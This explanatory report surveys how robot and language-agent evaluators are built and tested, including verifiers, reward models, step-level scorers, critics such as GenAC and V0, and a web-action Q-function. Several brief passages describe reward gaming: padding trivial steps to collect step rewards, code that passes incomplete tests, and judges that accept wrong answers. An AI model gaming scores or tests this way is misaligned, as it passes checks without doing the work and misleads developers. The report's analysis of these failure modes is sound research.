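RoboReward's grades were also more accurate than Gemini's on a separate set of recordings, with an average error of 0.67 compared with 0.91. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only two evaluators and two short tasks.

RoboValue ranks the same RoboReward model close to the bottom. The model scores 31 percent on the success test, which is worse than guessing, partly because ties count as errors and a model with five grades produces many ties. RoboReward was trained to grade short attempts after they ended, while RoboValue requires scores throughout long tasks. An evaluator that ranks low on RoboValue may therefore still be useful for training, and developers need to test it on the kind of judgement their training method uses.

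TOPReward, another weak performer on RoboValue, has also improved real robots. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six one-armed tasks and trained a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to steps that raised the TOPReward score. Over 60 trials, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, the total rose from 28.7 with plain imitation to 40.7. A score that rose by the same amount at every step would weight all steps equally, as plain imitation does. The improvement therefore probably came from information other than elapsed time, although with ten trials per task it could be due to chance.

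TOPReward's results also differ widely between tests. On 279 recordings of one-armed robots, the 32-billion-parameter version achieved 0.965 on a standard measure of how well a score separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TOPReward scored 59.8 out of 100 on RoboValue's success test, which measures nearly the same thing. The different tasks and robots may explain only part of the gap, because Chen and colleagues combined several questions into one score, while Liu and colleagues used only the basic question.

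The same scores can also give very different results depending on how the policy learns from them. Amin and colleagues used RECAP's advantages in an older method that gives better actions more weight in training. The resulting policy folded far fewer shirts per hour than the one trained with RECAP, although both learned from the same recordings.

There is less evidence about other kinds of robot. In Lee and colleagues' tests, RoboReward-8B's average error was 0.67 overall but 1.39 on recordings from a two-armed robot in Tokyo. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across datasets. The datasets also differ in their tasks and camera positions, so the robot's body may not explain these differences in error. All the real robots these researchers trained were arms handling objects, so the results may not apply to robots that walk or drive.

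## Critics, reward models and verifiers for language-model agents

A language model that writes an answer has an unusually simple transition model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds the next piece of text to the end. The model can therefore predict the result of each action exactly, which a robot can't. The reward is harder to handle because it usually comes only once, after what may be thousands of words of reasoning. An agent that edits software or books flights also has to finish before its success can be judged, and it can't predict with certainty how a website will respond to a click.

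### Five kinds of scorer

| Scorer | What it scores | What it needs | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Finished work | A program that can tell right from wrong | Code with tests, maths with known answers, formal proofs |
| Preference-trained reward model | Finished work | Thousands of human choices between pairs of answers | Anything people can compare |
| Step-level reward model | Each step | Labels for steps, from people or from many trial continuations | Work whose steps one can judge separately |
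| Critic | Unfinished work | Results from the agent it judges | Training an agent or choosing its next action |
| Rubric graded by a model | Usually finished work | Written criteria and a model that can apply them | Reports, advice and other work with no single right answer |

Suppose an agent has to repair a function that mishandles leap years. A verifier runs the repaired function on a list of dates and returns 1 if every result is right. It gives the same score whoever wrote the repair, but it checks only the dates that the verifier's author thought to include. A repair that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes any test on dates from 2000 to 2099, but it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year.

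A reward model trains on people's choices between two repairs. The usual method turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

```
P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))
```

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A reward model can score qualities that no test covers, such as how clear the code is, but a policy can over-optimise those scores.

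A rubric scores separate parts of the work, for example with three points for correct dates, one for readable code and one for a note explaining the change. A second language model reads the repair and awards the points. This avoids collecting comparisons, but whoever writes the rubric has to know beforehand what good work contains.

Step-level reward models and critics can both score unfinished work. A step-level model gives a high score to a good step, such as opening the right file. A critic estimates how likely a given agent is to succeed from the current state, so the same half-finished repair might score 0.9 for a strong agent and 0.3 for a weak one.

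Errors in step-level reward models and critics also have different effects. If a developer adds step scores to the reward, an error in those scores changes the agent's reward. For example, if each step that looks correct adds 0.1 points, 20 trivial steps add 2 points, more than the 1 point for a correct answer. A critic's estimate usually serves only as a baseline, which training subtracts from the final reward to see whether a run went better or worse than expected. A wrong baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change which behaviour it favours on average. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use this argument to defend critics. They also describe step-level reward models as easy to exploit and often poor at generalising, but they did not test one.

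### Why many training recipes dropped the critic

PPO, the standard algorithm in the Procgen experiments, trains a critic alongside the policy. For a language model, the critic is often as large as the policy itself, and it has to keep learning because its forecasts go out of date whenever the policy improves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this work. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing it with the others:

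```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Shan and colleagues estimate that a round of GRPO takes about 60% as much computation as a round of PPO.

But GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, a good first step raises this to 0.6, a mistake in the second step lowers it to 0.1, and the final answer is wrong. GRPO penalizes all the steps equally. With an accurate critic and the settings that Shan and colleagues used, a step's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before that step. The reward here is 0, so the first step gets −0.3, the second −0.6 and the third −0.1, and the mistake is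 penalized most. The good first step is also penalized in this answer, but its advantage averages +0.3 over many answers, because those that begin with it succeed 60 percent of the time.

GRPO also gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, all eight answers will be right in about two-thirds of groups. On hard tasks, developers may have to sample many answers to get useful comparisons, which uses up some of the computation they saved.

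### Critics that reason before answering

An ordinary critic reads an unfinished solution and returns a number in a single pass. Feng and Zhong's results suggest that some values are too complicated for such a network, and Shan and colleagues tested whether a larger critic helps. They kept one policy fixed, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base, and had it finish each of 14,190 partial solutions 16 times to estimate its chance of success from each one. They then trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict these chances, with ten training runs for each size.

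The ordinary critics had nearly the same average error at every size, and their errors varied widely between repetitions. Critics that wrote out their reasoning first had lower errors at every size, and larger ones had lower errors than smaller ones. Their errors also varied much less between repetitions.

The researchers' full method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), uses such a critic to train a policy:

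1. A program splits each answer into segments of about 120 tokens.
2. The critic reads the problem, the solution up to that point, the policy's size and its recent average success rate. It then writes about 300 tokens of reasoning about the problem's difficulty, the policy's ability and any progress or errors.
3. It ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10.
4. When the answer is finished, the critic receives a reward of 1 − (result − estimate)², where the result is 1 or 0.

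This reward encourages accurate probability estimates. If the true chance of success is 0.6, a critic that outputs 0.6 receives an average reward of 0.76, while one that outputs 1 receives only 0.6.

A strong language model can't simply replace a trained critic. The table shows the mean squared error of several critics, with and without information about the policy's size and success rate. A critic that always answered 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25.

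| Critic | With information | Without information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same after further training on real results | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Even with the extra information, GPT-5's typical error was about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shan and colleagues point out that language models do much better as judges of finished answers. Forecasting success requires knowledge of the policy as well as the subject knowledge needed to judge an answer, and two hints about the policy were not enough. The much smaller Qwen model became more accurate than GPT-5 after training on the policy's results.

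The reasoning critic's advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. The next table again shows mean squared errors, for two critics trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems.

| Test problems | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52% |
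| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The errors can be compared within a row but not between rows. Both critics did well on AIME, for example, probably because the policy solves so few of these problems that a guess near 0 is usually right. On the science questions, the reasoning critic had about half the error of the other critic, even though it hadn't trained on any.

Shan and colleagues also tested whether the critics could pick the best of several possible next segments. With two candidates, the ordinary critic was right 60 percent of the time and the reasoning critic 71 percent. With eight, the figures fell to 20 and 33 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random choice. Some misses may be near ties, because the researchers estimated each candidate's true value from only 32 continuations.

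These better estimates improved the policy only modestly. After 200 training steps, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 50.0 percent with GRPO and 50.9 percent with an ordinary critic, each averaged over three runs. GenAC reached 51.9 percent in a single run, less than a point above the ordinary critic's best run. Its lead came almost entirely from two of the six benchmarks. GenAC also took about 3.8 times as much computation per step as GRPO, so the test doesn't show which method would do better with equal computation.

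### A critic that reads the policy's record

When a critic needs information about the policy, a developer can give it the policy's past results. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a value model that takes a new prompt and 256 earlier ones, each marked as solved or failed, and estimates the chance that the policy will solve the new one. When the policy changes, the developer only has to replace the list of results. The transformer that estimated robot values from examples in its input used the same idea, but V0 scores only the opening prompt, so it can't identify which step of an answer went wrong.

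During training, V0 could reduce its error by estimating a policy's overall strength and ignoring the prompt, since a policy that solved 200 of its last 256 prompts, for example, will probably solve the next one. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a training term that compares two prompts given to the same policy, one it solved and one it failed. The policy's overall strength is the same for both and cancels out, so V0 has to learn what makes a prompt difficult.

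Researchers tested the value model V0 on three language models as GRPO training gradually changed them. They measured how often it rated a solved prompt above a failed one, where chance is 50 percent. V0 scored 88 to 91 percent, and an ordinary critic that kept training alongside the policy scored 83 to 90 percent. When the researchers removed every test prompt from the earlier training data, V0 fell to between 69 and 71 percent, and the ordinary critic fell to between 51 and 56 percent, close to chance. Much of the accuracy in the easier test therefore probably came from prompts that V0 and the critic had already seen in training.

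The easier test also included a mathematics reward model with 72 billion parameters, which scored the prompts without answers and reached between 54 and 69 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since such models normally score answers, but it shows again that a developer can't use a general estimate of difficulty to tell what a particular policy can do.

V0 was trained on mathematics, and its accuracy stayed fairly stable on harder competition problems and on GPQA's science questions. Developers can use its forecasts to decide how many answers GRPO should sample for each prompt, avoiding prompts that the policy will almost always solve or fail. Allocating samples this way improved results on a set of olympiad problems by about 2 percent over a similar method without V0. Developers can also use V0 to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly.

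### Choosing actions on the web

Critics can also guide an agent that has already been trained. In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) used a vision-language model, without further training, to propose three actions on a web page, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box. A small Q-function with about 11 million parameters scored each proposal from the task, the screenshot and the earlier actions, and the agent took the one with the highest value.

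The Q-function learned from recorded runs, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. Its training method, implicit Q-learning, does not need to estimate the value of actions missing from those runs. It estimates the value of a state by giving more weight to the better recorded actions. If half the recorded actions in a state lead to a value of 1 and half to 0, an ordinary average gives 0.5. With the settings used for the two open models in the study, the method gives the better actions a weight of 0.7 and the worse ones 0.3, so the state value is 0.7.

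On 590 tasks across 15 live websites, the Q-function raised success from 38.8 to 55.7 percent with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 69.1 to 76.6 percent with the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 82.4 to 88.8 percent with GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 proposed three actions and a program picked one at random, success fell to 72.1 percent, so having more options didn't explain the gains.

The training runs seem to have used the benchmark's own tasks, so a separate test on new websites is better evidence of generalisation. The researchers trained one Q-function on Google Flights and another on three other travel sites, two for flights and one for cruises. They tested both on Google Flights with the 7-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 26.2 ± 6.4 percent without a Q-function, 48.3 ± 6.2 percent with the one trained on Google Flights, and 42.7 ± 5.8 percent with the one trained on the other sites.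 The last two ranges overlap, so the test doesn't establish that training on the target site was better. Both lie above the baseline's range, which suggests that some of the learning transferred between travel sites. But learning from the other sites took more runs, perhaps because their tasks were harder and produced fewer successes.

Changing the policy did more harm. The next table shows success on all 590 tasks when the Q-function had learned from another model's runs.

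| Source of the Q-function's training runs | 7-billion-parameter policy | 72-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| No Q-function | 38.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 69.5% |

At least 60 percent of the gain disappeared in every case. Biré and colleagues treat this as a change of action space, because each model proposes its own kinds of action. It is also a change of policy, since an action that sets up a good position for GPT-4.1 may be of little use to an agent that can't continue from there.

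GPT-4.1, used as a judge without further training, did nearly as well as the Q-function. When it chose among the 7-billion-parameter model's proposals, the success rate was 54.3 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for the Q-function, a difference within the margin of error. With the larger model's proposals, the rates were 73.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 76.6 percent for the Q-function. The Q-function is much cheaper to run, but a developer who lacks the thousands of recorded runs needed to train one could start with a judge.

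As with SeeQ, the Q-function can choose only among the actions the policy proposes. Biré and colleagues examined a flight search that the smaller agent always failed and GPT-4.1 always completed, and treated GPT-4.1's actions as correct. At half of the steps, the policy did not propose the correct action. When it did, the Q-function picked that action only 27 percent of the time, slightly less often than a random choice among three would. Both the policy and the Q-function therefore contributed to the failure, although this is one especially difficult task and other actions may also have worked.

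### When no program can check the result

With a reliable verifier, an agent can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, 500 attempts have a 99 percent chance of including at least one right answer, which the verifier will find. If the verifier is replaced by a judge that accepts every right answer but also 2 percent of the wrong ones, the judge will accept on average 5 right answers and about 10 wrong ones. An agent that picks one of these at random will be wrong about two times in three. The same problem arises in training, where such a judge would reward wrong answers along with right ones.

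According to The Decoder's 2026 article *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses this difference to explain why language models have improved faster at code and mathematics than at writing or consulting, since reinforcement learning needs automatic feedback. The article also mentions rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for all kinds of work, but nothing concrete had come of them by the time it was published.

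In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had frontier agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is good evidence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

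Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task length at which agents should succeed 80 percent of the time, as extrapolated from benchmark scores, with the lengths OpenAI and Google report from their own work. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation rather than the kind of task.

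How easily a result can be checked is only one of the things that make work easy or hard for an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those involving writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a broader breakdown of the same data, with success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The order would probably be reversed if success depended only on verifiability. But a message to colleagues has no test suite, so the success rate for communication depends on how strictly someone judges the messages. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people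 a lot of effort to correct.

Agents are improving at this messier work too. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on those that would take four to eight. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training on verifiable tasks.

Rubrics might narrow the gap by turning one vague judgement into several specific ones. Flora, the robot evaluator trained partly on rubrics, did best at telling similar instructions apart, but its size may also have helped. But a rubric covers only what its author listed, so a research report can earn every point for its sources, method and structure and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow.

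The evidence for transfer from verifiable tasks is also limited. GenAC's critic and V0 both transferred to some extent from mathematics to science, but the science questions also had answer keys. A more demanding test would be to train an evaluator on work with known answers and then have it judge work without them.

Recent tests by the nonprofit METR come closer to measuring that ability, although they don't isolate the effect of such training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR had previously found that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every four months, and it has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, both about evaluation.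 In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.
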